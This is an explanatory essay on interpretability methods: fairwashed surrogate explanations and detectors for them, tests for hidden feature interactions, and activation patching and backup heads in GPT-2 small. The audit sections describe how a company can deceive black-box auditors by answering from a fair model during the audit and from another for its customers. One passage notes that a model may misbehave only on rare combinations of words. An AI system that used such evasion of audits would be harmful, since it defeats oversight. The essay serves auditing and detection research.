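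An explanation can also create trust without imitating the model. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and everybody else will pass, which is an AND rule on race and gender. Its accuracy was high, at 93.7%, but lower than the 94.8% from predicting that everybody passes. All 83 participants saw eight candidates with the model's predictions. One group saw nothing more, a second also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw those figures plus charts of each candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All of this information was true, but it didn't reveal the rule.

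The participants who saw the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and rated their trust higher than those who saw the least (25.3 compared with 16.8). Among those who saw the least, 12 of 28 mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either other group, though nobody described the rule correctly. The effect on perceived fairness is less certain, because ratings of racial fairness rose with more information but ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly.

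Better charts may help people recognize an unfair model. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports that when people better understood an explanation of a biased model, they noticed more bias and trusted the model less.

Data scientists can miss faults in the data behind a model even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model of the census data, six with plots of a GAM and five with SHAP plots of boosted trees. The researchers had planted common faults in the data. For example, they had replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, which made the predictions jump at that age. Four of the 11 found this, three noticed that two columns recorded the same information about education, and only one noticed that several job categories were duplicates.

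Kaur and colleagues concluded from these sessions and a survey of 197 data scientists that users trust both tools too much and that few can accurately describe what the plots show. Participants leaned towards deploying the model even when they saw something suspicious or the researchers gave them nonsensical explanations, though experienced people did so less.

### Detecting a fairwashed surrogate

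Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, look for the pattern of errors that fairwashing leaves behind. For each group, they calculate two rates:

T = the share of the model's approvals that the surrogate also approves

F = the share of the model's rejections that the surrogate approves

In the bank example, T is 1 for both groups. F is 0 for men and 10 out of 30, or one third, for women. The method, FRAUD-Detect, combines such differences between the groups into a single number, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and raises an alarm when the divergence exceeds a threshold.

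The threshold cannot be zero, because honest surrogates also tend to hide some unfairness. If T and F are the same in both groups,

surrogate's gap = (T − F) · model's gap

With T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, the bank's gap of 20 points shrinks to 16. Shamsabadi and colleagues present this as a proof that nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing when the black box is unfair. But the proof assumes that the surrogate never looks less fair than the model, and the surrogate with the 45,000 threshold looks less fair.

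In their tests, the divergence grew as the surrogates understated the unfairness more. On COMPAS, halving the gap shown by decision trees that imitated a random forest quadrupled the divergence. The researchers then considered a company that knows about the detector and tries to stay below its threshold. For one model with a gap of 0.214, a threshold of 0.2 still allowed a surrogate with no gap. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised the smallest possible gap to 0.107. A surrogate with that gap would still understate the unfairness by half without being detected, although Shamsabadi and colleagues describe their detector as robust to such a company.

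FRAUD-Detect also requires the model's decisions and each person's group, which are enough to calculate the model's own gap without a surrogate. In the bank example, the auditor could count the approvals and find that the model approved 60% of the men and 40% of the women. The detector is useful for judging whether the company's explanation was misleading, which is a separate question from whether its decisions were unfair.

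### When the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) extends the concern from surrogates to explanations of single decisions. Developers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation, but a bank that has rejected an applicant wants one the applicant cannot contest. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the model and the reference data, and there is often no uniquely correct choice.

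The reference data alone can decide whether gender appears to matter. Take a woman who earns 35,000, whom the bank's model rejects. Count approval as 1 and rejection as 0, and calculate her marginal Shapley values against three sets of applicants:

| Compared with | Average approval | Value of gender | Value of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Women only | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
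| Applicants in the same income band | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Each row adds up to her prediction of 0. A bank that compares her only with other women can truthfully report that gender contributed nothing, because everyone in the comparison has the same gender.

Bordt and colleagues found similar freedom to choose among explanations in ordinary datasets. In German credit data, each person had more than 100 counterfactual explanations (changes that would have reversed the decision). In diabetes data, a linear regression and a random forest made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP values could differ considerably even in those cases. A company could therefore obtain a different explanation by switching to an equally accurate model, and an auditor would have trouble proving that the choice was improper.

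Bordt and colleagues use European law to explain why this freedom matters. On their 2022 reading, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no general right to an explanation. Articles 13 to 15 required organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Article 22 restricted fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects and, where it allowed them, gave people the right to human intervention and to contest the result. Recital 71 mentioned an explanation, but recitals are not binding in the way that articles are. The EU's AI Act, then still a draft, would have required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, but it did not specify a technical method. Bordt and colleagues asked legislators to clarify these duties in the final text, so their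 reading is not a guide to current obligations.

### Auditing decisions instead of explanations

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the company's explanations and test the decisions directly. Checking that an explanation matches the model already requires query access, and an examiner with that access can measure approval rates on data they choose. They accept that explanations remain useful when everyone involved wants the same thing. They also suggest that inherently interpretable models may be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this.

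A company can mislead an auditor even in a direct audit if it controls what the auditor sees. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes earlier work in which companies could fool auditors by publishing a biased sample of decisions or changing the model's outputs during the audit. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) develops ways to alter audit data so that it appears to meet a fairness standard, and statistical tests to detect the changes.

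It may take only a few false answers to pass an audit. Under a common US standard, the disadvantaged group's approval rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. The bank's ratio is 40% divided by 60%, or 67%. If the bank falsely reported four more women as approved, their approval rate would rise to 48% and the ratio to exactly 80%.

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) that an auditor who sees only a company's audit interface cannot detect manipulated answers that meet the fairness threshold. The company can answer from a fair model during the audit and use another for its customers. The researchers propose comparing the audit answers with an independent source, such as decisions that real users received.

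The two sources need not match perfectly. In an experiment on the census data, the auditor had to infer gender from first names and was right 94.2% of the time, so an honest company would show mismatches in about 5.8% of checks. If a company falsified 10% of its answers, mismatches would rise to about 14.6%, or roughly 19 in 127 checks instead of 7. With 127 checks among 750 queries, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues reached a 70% chance of detecting manipulation. The auditor must estimate the normal mismatch rate independently, because the company could inflate it to hide false answers.

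Even with reliable decisions, an auditor cannot tell from a gap in approval rates alone what causes it. A bank that ignores gender could approve women at a lower rate if the women who applied earned less than the men. The auditor has to compare people who differ only in the feature being tested, as with age and driving experience. Here, the discrimination is visible only in the middle income band, where the model approves all ten men and none of the ten women.

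## Tests that reveal hidden interactions, and what they miss

An auditor checking for discrimination already knows which feature to test. More often, nobody knows in advance which features interact or where, so an analyst has to search. The available tests differ greatly in cost, and each can miss interactions that another would find. A small function shows what the basic ones compute:

f = x₁ + 10·XOR(x₁, x₂)

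Each feature is 0 or 1, and XOR is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. All four combinations are equally common:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 10 |
| x₁ = 1 | 11 | 1 |

Partial dependence makes both features look unimportant, since the curve for x₁ rises by only 1 and the curve for x₂ is flat.

### Four predictions

The four-point difference is the test that takes the least computation. Here it is 1 − 11 − 10 + 0 = −20. A non-zero result proves that the features interact on that output scale, but a zero rules out an interaction only across the four chosen inputs, as in the ReLU example. For the bank's model, the four-point difference for men and women is zero with incomes of 25,000 and 45,000, but 1 or −1 with incomes of 25,000 and 35,000.

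### The loss from an additive surrogate

One test fits an additive surrogate to the model and measures how much of the model's output the surrogate fails to reproduce. It needs one prediction per case, plus the work of fitting the curves. The best surrogate for f outputs 5 when x₁ is 0 and 6 when x₁ is 1. It is off by 5 in every cell and explains only 1% of the variance. A perfect fit would mean the model is additive on the data at hand.

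Tan and colleagues trained surrogates on the outputs of neural networks, with and without pairwise terms:

| Data | Measure | Network | Additive surrogate | Surrogate with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bikeshare | Error | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Loan | Error | 1.91 | 2.35 | 2.13 |
| Pneumonia | AUC | 0.8218 | 0.8224 | 0.8223 |
| FICO credit | AUC | 0.7937 | 0.7942 | 0.7944 |

The bicycle network clearly depends on interactions, and not all of them are pairwise. The last two rows are weaker evidence of additivity than they seem, because the scores compare each model with the true outcomes, not with the network. A surrogate and a network can be equally accurate and still give different predictions for many patients. A test for interactions should compare their outputs directly.

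A poor fit does not always indicate an interaction either. A sparse linear surrogate for the bicycle network had an error of 1.39, and much of the gap between that and 0.98 comes from forcing curved effects into straight lines. A good fit can hide an interaction if the features are correlated, as with the product that two curves fit to 99%, or if the interaction affects few cases, which keeps the average loss small.

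### Individual curves

Unlike the surrogate's loss, the individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot shows which features interact. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues developed it in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013). The plot has one curve per case, which shows how the prediction changes as one feature varies and the others keep their observed values. With 1,000 cases and 20 values of the feature, this takes 20,000 predictions. Partial dependence is the average of these curves.

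For f, the curve for x₁ rises from 0 to 11 when x₂ is 0 and falls from 10 to 1 when x₂ is 1. The two lines cross, so they are not parallel (the same shape at different heights). If all the curves for a feature are parallel, that feature does not interact with any of the others, at least for the combinations of the other features' values that appear in the data.

Goldstein and colleagues simulated an outcome that rises with x₂ at a slope of 5 when x₃ is positive and falls at the same rate when x₃ is negative. They fitted boosted trees, and the partial dependence curve for x₂ was almost flat, while the curves for individual observations rose or fell. In a random forest for Boston house prices, the average curve for the age of the homes was also largely flat. Shifting the individual curves to start at the same point showed that predicted prices rose with age in some neighbourhoods and fell in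 others. Colouring the curves by number of rooms suggested that the relationship was positive where homes had more rooms than the median and negative where they had fewer.

Colouring the curves by one feature at a time shows which features interact only if a single feature separates the curves. For example, a three-way XOR is 1 when an odd number of its three features are 1. Half its curves for x₁ rise and half fall, but colouring them by x₂ or x₃ alone leaves both kinds in each colour. The plot shows that x₁ interacts with something but not with what. A few unusual curves among thousands are also easy to overlook.

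### The H-statistic

To identify the partner, Friedman and Popescu proposed a statistic for each pair in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. With every partial dependence function centred to average zero over the data,

H²ⱼₖ = Σᵢ [PDⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ) − PDⱼ(xᵢⱼ) − PDₖ(xᵢₖ)]² / Σᵢ PDⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ)²

H² is the share of the pair's joint partial dependence that the two single curves miss. For f, the squared errors over the four cells add up to 100 and the squared joint values add up to 101, so H² is 0.99.

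The H-statistic takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 cases, the joint function alone can take a million predictions for each pair of features. *Model Transparency and Interpretability*, a 2022 survey with an application to insurance, notes that analysts can use a subsample but that this makes H unstable.

A zero means that the pair's average joint effect is additive, but the two features may still interact. In the three-way XOR, fixing any two features leaves the average at 0.5, so every pairwise numerator is zero. A similar statistic for triples would detect the effect, but the analyst has to know which triple to test.

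The denominator causes a different problem because it contains only the pair's own effect. If the model also had a term 100x₃, the XOR would account for 1% of the variance and an additive surrogate would explain the other 99%, but H² for x₁ and x₂ would still be 0.99. When a pair has almost no effect, H² divides one tiny number by another. This may explain why, in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018), H missed the only true interaction in simulated data and was highest for two pairs of features that had no effect on the outcome. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of the whole model if the aim is to find influential interactions.

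They also compare H with its value when no interaction exists. To estimate that value, they fit an additive model, add its shuffled errors to its predictions to create artificial outcomes, refit the original kind of model to these outcomes, and recalculate H. In a simulation with 100 independent features, of which eight mattered, this comparison correctly identified one interacting trio and one interacting pair, and found no interactions for the three features with additive effects.

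Correlated features weaken the method. Apley (2016) stresses in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* that partial dependence then relies on predictions far outside the training data, so H does too. In the earlier table of drivers, H² for age and licence is 0 if the model outputs 16 for the impossible driver, 0.13 if it outputs 4, and 0.52 if it outputs 40, even though the predictions for real drivers are the same in all three cases.

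An accurate model can also contain interactions that do not exist in the process behind the data. If two features are nearly equal, a model can use x₁x₂ in place of x₁² and predict just as well. H then describes the model correctly, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the two features interact in the world.

### Shapley values for pairs

Interaction indices extend Shapley values from single features to pairs and larger groups. They apply the four-point difference to the average predictions v(S) from which Shapley values are calculated:

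Δⱼₖ(S) = v(S ∪ {j, k}) − v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S ∪ {k}) + v(S)

The Shapley interaction index averages this over all sets S of the other features, with equal weight for each set size. For f at (1, 1), the index is 1 − 6 − 5.5 + 5.5 = −5. The ordinary Shapley values there are −2 and −2.5. Each includes half of the −5, but this can't be seen from the values alone.

With three or more features, the average can mislead. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) work through the three-way XOR in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*. Its average prediction stays at 0.5 until all three features are fixed. For a case with output 1, Δ₁₂ is therefore 0 when x₃ is free and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 when x₃ is fixed. The Shapley interaction index averages these two values, which gives 0.25 for every pair, or −0.25 when the output is 0. A reader would see three pairwise interactions, but the function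 has only a joint effect of all three features. Aghilar and colleagues also prove that two newer indices, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-SHAP, assign zero to every pair.

Those zeros appear only if the index also reports a value for the triple, which then receives the whole effect of plus or minus 0.5. If Shapley–Taylor is limited to pairs, its values must still sum to the gap between the prediction and the average, so each pair gets a third of the effect. The fault therefore lies more in stopping at pairs than in using a single number for each group. Aghilar and colleagues say that their theorem concerns this example and is not a universal impossibility result.

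### Squaring before averaging

ArchDetect, the detector by Tsang and colleagues, compares the case of interest with a neutral baseline, such as a sentence with its words blanked out, instead of averaging predictions. For each pair of features, it calculates the four-point difference twice, once with the other features at the case's values and once with them at the baseline, and averages the squares. In the three-way XOR, the differences for x₁ and x₂ are 2 and −2, which would cancel in a plain average, but their squares are both 4. ArchDetect then merges overlapping pairs, so the three pairs become one group of three features.

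For each pair of features, ArchDetect examines only two settings of the other features, all at the case's values or all at baseline, so the number of predictions grows with the square of the number of features. A thorough search would cover all 2ᵖ⁻² settings, where p is the number of features. ArchDetect would give every pair a zero for a rule that applies only when three features have the case's values and three others have baseline values, because changing one pair in either setting can't satisfy the rule. Tsang and colleagues assume that such mixtures are unlikely to matter, which is more plausible for blanked-out words than for medical measurements, where a low value can be as informative as a high one.

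On three synthetic functions, ArchDetect ranked the interacting pairs perfectly, while two Shapley indices had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. Tsang and colleagues designed these functions around the settings that ArchDetect examines, so the comparison favours their method.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic features

Aghilar and colleagues propose replacing the pair score with three numbers per feature. They measure how much a feature reduces the prediction error when one adds it to a set of known features, filling in the unknown ones at random. The smallest reduction over all sets is the feature's unique contribution, U. If π is the reduction when the feature is the first one known, then

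redundancy R = π − U

synergy S = largest reduction − π

The earlier OR and AND rules show the difference. The table uses squared error, with the model's own output as the target. The case being explained has both features equal to 1, though the last row applies to any case.

| Rule | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| AND | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Three-way XOR | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

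Either feature alone can determine the output of OR, so each is redundant once the other is known, whereas a feature in the three-way XOR is useless until the other two are known. On a synthetic dataset with eight features, the estimates of unique contribution had a correlation of 0.98 with the true roles, and the estimates of pairwise synergy had a correlation of 0.91.

These numbers show how a feature cooperates but not with which other features, so Aghilar and colleagues calculate separate scores for pairs. Each number also depends on an extreme value, which can come from a single unrealistic combination of inputs. An exact calculation needs the error for every subset of features. The researchers could do this for ten components of a language model, but for X-ray images divided into 196 patches they had to sample subsets. A sample may miss the subset in which a patch helps least, so the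 estimate of U can be too high.

### Searching among 2ᵖ subsets

The number of subsets limits every exhaustive method. Ten features have 1,024 subsets and twenty have about a million. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs, about 166 million triples and more than 10³⁰⁰ subsets. Kang, Butler and colleagues report in *SPEX* (2025) that earlier interaction indices could handle only about 20 inputs.

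SPEX reaches about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter and that each involves few words. It masks different sets of words, records the model's output, and writes the output as

f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S ∩ T| · F(T)

where S is the set of words left in place, T runs over all subsets, and F(T) is the weight of subset T. If 1 means "left in place", the weights for the small XOR function are 5.5 for the empty set, −0.5 for x₁, 0 for x₂ and −5 for the pair. These are the functional ANOVA terms, up to sign, when one keeps each word independently half the time.

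SPEX searches for interactions with methods from error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a noisy signal. It chooses masks that add many weights into one sum. If only one weight in a sum is large, shifting the masks changes the sign of the sum in a pattern that identifies the words that weight belongs to. In a 100-word text, SPEX needs about 20,000 predictions to find interactions of up to five words, although there are 75 million groups of five.

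In the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", per-feature methods give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, while SPEX finds that the two words interact as a double negative. Kang and colleagues found that SPEX reproduced model outputs up to 20% better than per-feature methods on long inputs across three language tasks. On questions that require combining several sentences, the interactions it found also matched the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

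Tens of thousands of predictions per explanation are still too many for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They fitted boosted trees to the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs, then extracted the weights from the trees. About 200 weights were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. In tests on films, encyclopedia articles and captioned images, the explanations were roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than those of a sparse linear model. The linear model stopped improving as the number of masks grew, as one would expect if what it failed to capture consisted of interactions.

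The saving also depends on the assumption that important interactions come with important smaller ones among the same words. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 inputs from two tasks. For the interactions with the largest weights, over 80% of the subsets formed by leaving out one word also had weights among the largest. A pure XOR violates the assumption because all its smaller subsets have zero weight. Trees are built one split at a time, and a first split on any of the XOR's features doesn't improve the fit. Safety researchers may care about such cases, for example a model that misbehaves only when several unremarkable words occur together.

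Both papers measure fidelity on random masks, which remove about half the words. An explanation that predicts a model's response to such fragments may be less accurate for ordinary edits to a sentence.

### Models that display their interactions

A GA2M gives each selected pair of features its own heat map, so no search for interactions is needed after training. This leaves the reader more to inspect, since 11 features have 55 possible pairs. The single-feature curves also have an unambiguous meaning only after purification.

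In *Regionally Additive Models*, Gkolemis, Tzerefos and colleagues (2023) use several curves per feature instead of one, each for a different region of the data. Take a model that outputs 8x₂ when x₁ is positive and x₃ is 0, and outputs 0 otherwise. The condition holds in a quarter of cases, so a GAM learns a slope of 2 for x₂, which is wrong in every case. A regionally additive model (RAM) has one curve with slope 8 for that quarter and a flat one for the rest.

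To find the regions, Gkolemis and colleagues train a neural network and measure how much each feature's slope varies between cases. They split the data on other features wherever this reduces the variation enough, then fit the additive curves. In the next table, "RAM with pairs" adds pairwise terms, and errors are in standard deviations of the outcome.

| Data | GAM | RAM | GA2M | RAM with pairs | Neural network |
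|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 0.734 | 0.563 | 0.438 | 0.412 | 0.389 |
| California houses | 0.819 | 0.754 | 0.774 | 0.739 | 0.533 |

In the bicycle data, a single split was enough to show that rentals peak at commuting times on working days and in the afternoon on other days. A GAM has to merge these two patterns into one curve for the hour. In the housing data, the method turned eight features into 16 curves and still left most of the gap to the neural network. Gkolemis and colleagues allow up to eight regions per feature, and a reader must check which region a case belongs to before using any curve. The search also adds one split at a time, so it would stop immediately on a three-way XOR, where no single split makes the effects more uniform.

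To test what readers can manage, Tan and colleagues gave 24 people with machine-learning training either additive curves or a decision tree for the bicycle network, each with five features. Of those given the curves, 45% ranked all the features correctly and 42% described the rush-hour peaks. Nobody given the tree did either task correctly. In a smaller comparison with two features and 14 people, everyone given the tree could work out how a change in temperature would alter a prediction, but only 14% of those given the curves could. The study did not test heat maps or regional curves, so it doesn't show how many interactions a person can read before the display becomes as opaque as the model.

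## Neural networks: measuring one component at a time

The tests so far treat a model as a function of its input features. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how neural networks compute their outputs, instead ask what each internal component contributes. In a language model, one component's effect can depend on the others, just as drug A's effect depends on drug B. This is easy to miss because the model adds its components' outputs together.

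### The residual stream

Today's language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Attention heads copy information from one token's stream to another's, and small networks called MLPs process each token separately. Each of these components reads the stream, computes an output and adds it to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each token that could come next.

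Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as the sum of all previous layers' outputs and the token's original numbers. They call attention heads "independent and additive". If Cᵢ is the output of component i, the logit of a given token is

logit = b + Σᵢ w·Cᵢ

where w holds the weight that each number in the stream has for that token. The term w·Cᵢ is the component's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, point out that w and b vary with the input, because the model first divides the stream by a measure of its size, a step known as layer normalisation.

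The formula resembles a GAM with one term per component, but the terms are not separate functions, because each Cᵢ depends on what component i read from the stream and therefore on the outputs of earlier components. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that adding a vector v to the stream halfway through the model does not simply change the final stream by v, because every later layer reads a different input and passes it through nonlinear functions. The note adds that one can write the last layer of any neural network as a weighted sum of layer outputs by giving all but the last a weight of zero, so the additive form guarantees nothing about how the model responds to changes.

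Additive edits to the residual stream often work in practice. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, report that most effects they see are roughly additive in logits. But they observed this in trained models, and the architecture doesn't guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues worked mainly with models without MLPs, and called this a major weakness.

### Patching in two directions

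A direct effect leaves out whatever a component does by influencing later components. To include that influence, researchers use activation patching, which replaces a component's activity with its activity on another input. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" differ only in the landmark, so patching a component affects the answer only if its activity depends on the landmark.

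There are two ways to patch. In noising, one runs the model on the original ("clean") prompt and gives one component its activity from the altered ("corrupted") prompt. In denoising, one runs the model on the corrupted prompt and gives one component its clean activity. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two measure different quantities. Write Y(rest, component) for the output, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. The "rest" is everything that reaches later layers without passing through the component, and the later layers recompute their outputs in every run. Then

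noising: NIE = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

denoising: PIE = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

interaction: INT = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

and so

NIE = PIE + INT

The abbreviations stand for natural indirect effect, pure indirect effect and mediated interaction. They come from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. INT is the same four-point difference as before, with the component and the rest of the model as the two features.

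Suppose a model has only two heads, A and B, and both carry the right answer on the clean prompt and neither does on the corrupted one. The output is 1 if the model answers correctly. Here are the results for head A when either head is enough, and when the model needs both:

| | Y(1, 1) | Y(1, 0) | Y(0, 1) | Y(0, 0) | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
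| Both heads are necessary | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Head B has the same values. When either head is enough, noising gives both a score of zero, although corrupting both at once destroys the answer. When both heads are necessary, denoising gives both a score of zero. Heimersheim and Nanda use the same two cases to argue that researchers should choose deliberately between noising and denoising. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, noising is the default in current work, so the usual error is to overlook components that can substitute for each other.

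### The name-completion circuit and its backup heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found this kind of redundancy in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* studied how the model completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, such as "Mary and John were at the shop, and John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56.

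They traced the task to a circuit of 26 heads, where a circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. Several heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Four "S-inhibition" heads use this information to direct attention away from "John", and three "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the output. Two "negative name movers" make the right answer less likely, perhaps because this limits confident mistakes.

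To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once, replacing each head's activity with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had started to copy the name. They called the eight strongest of these heads "backup name movers", although only four closely resemble the originals. Removing heads one at a time from the intact model would not have revealed that other heads take over the copying.

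In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the takeover on their own set of prompts. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation was caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that attention layers compensate for one another even in models trained without it. Rushing and Nanda found the same for single heads in several model families. The compensation was generally incomplete, but it varied widely between prompts and sometimes exceeded the effect of the removed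 head.

Some of this compensation happens without a backup head. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, and a head in the last layer contributes 0.5 of it. Removing that head makes the residual stream smaller, so layer normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything else. If it amplifies the rest by 2%, the logit becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for about 30% of the compensation for lost direct effects.

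### What a single head's score contains

Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculated all three quantities for every head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of prompts. In each corrupted prompt, three unrelated names replaced the original ones. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
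| L10H10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 |
| L5H5 | Detects the repeated name | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 ranks first of the 144 heads by pure effect, but its interaction with the rest of the model cancels almost 90% of that effect, and it ranks only twelfth by noising. L9H6 drops from second to 142nd because corrupting it alone improves the model's answers. Someone who kept only the heads with the largest signed noising scores would discard L9H6, one of the three heads that copy the name to the output.

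Ranking by PIE creates the opposite problem. Nine heads help to detect the repeated name. Noising ranks all nine in the top 26, but denoising ranks only L5H5 that high, in nineteenth place. Restoring one detector has almost no effect because the corrupted prompt contains no repeated name and the heads that would use the signal are also corrupted. Neither ranking is simply correct, because NIE measures how much performance drops when a head is lost while the rest of the model works normally, and PIE measures how much performance the head can restore by itself.

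These figures are also averages over prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of PIE was larger than the magnitude of its mean, so even a head's average pure effect is a poor guide to its effect on a particular sentence.

### Removing groups of heads

Researchers usually study heads one at a time and then draw conclusions about a set of them. For a set C, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

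effect of corrupting C = Σ NIE of each component + Σ cross-interactions

with one cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components. For a pair, it is the effect of corrupting both minus the two separate effects. A positive value means that each component matters more once the other is gone. In the two-head example where either is enough, corrupting both costs 1 and corrupting either costs 0, so the cross-interaction is +1.

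The same formula works for two groups of heads. In GPT-2 small, the circuit's 26 heads form one group and the other 118 form the second:

| Heads corrupted | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Corrupting every head does less damage than corrupting the circuit alone. The cross-interaction is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, or −2.52 when calculated from unrounded values. The other heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is corrupted, pushing the model towards the wrong name, so they have no fixed contribution that can be added to the circuit's. Corrupting every head did less damage than corrupting the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

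MLPs interact in this way too. In another task, GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Replacing one early MLP's activity with an average lowered performance by 0.374, and replacing the next MLP's activity lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops.

A head's INT does not show what it interacts with. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether the eight backup heads have larger effects when the name movers are removed. Three of the four that resemble name movers had a negative INT, as expected of redundant heads, yet their effects hardly changed. L10H2's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, although its INT was a negligible −0.07.

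### Searching for what one-at-a-time tests miss

Wang and colleagues knew that their own account might be incomplete, so they proposed a demanding test. Let F be the average logit difference, M the whole model and C the circuit. For every subset K of the circuit, the gap

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In other words, the circuit and the model should respond in the same way to any damage. A circuit that contains only one of two redundant parts fails, because removing that part disables the circuit but not the model.

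A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could test only a sample. The gap was small for random subsets and for whole groups such as the name movers. But the circuit, which is the standard reference in the field, failed their hardest test, in which they built subsets one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

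Later methods mostly stopped searching over groups of components in order to run faster. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a procedure that starts at the output, patches the connections into it to identify the important ones, and repeats this for the components they come from. If such a procedure drops every part whose removal is harmless, it will drop one of two redundant heads and keep the other, which has become essential. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributes incomplete circuits to this kind of redundancy, which standard methods often detect only in part.

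Gong and colleagues propose a search that takes fewer runs than testing every subset. An analyst first chooses a set of primary heads, then measures each remaining head's effect with the primary heads present and with them removed. The heads whose effects grow most after the removal are the likely backups. The number of runs is proportional to the number of heads, and the change in a head's effect includes its interactions of every order with the removed set. Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can give the same results as an irrelevant head in every single-component measurement of the intact model.

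On the IOI task, their ranking separated the eight documented backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that uses only the intact model. This seems to conflict with the other study's finding that the effects of three backups hardly changed, but the two studies measure different things. Gong and colleagues track the size of the change across all possible next tokens, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues track only the logit difference between two names.

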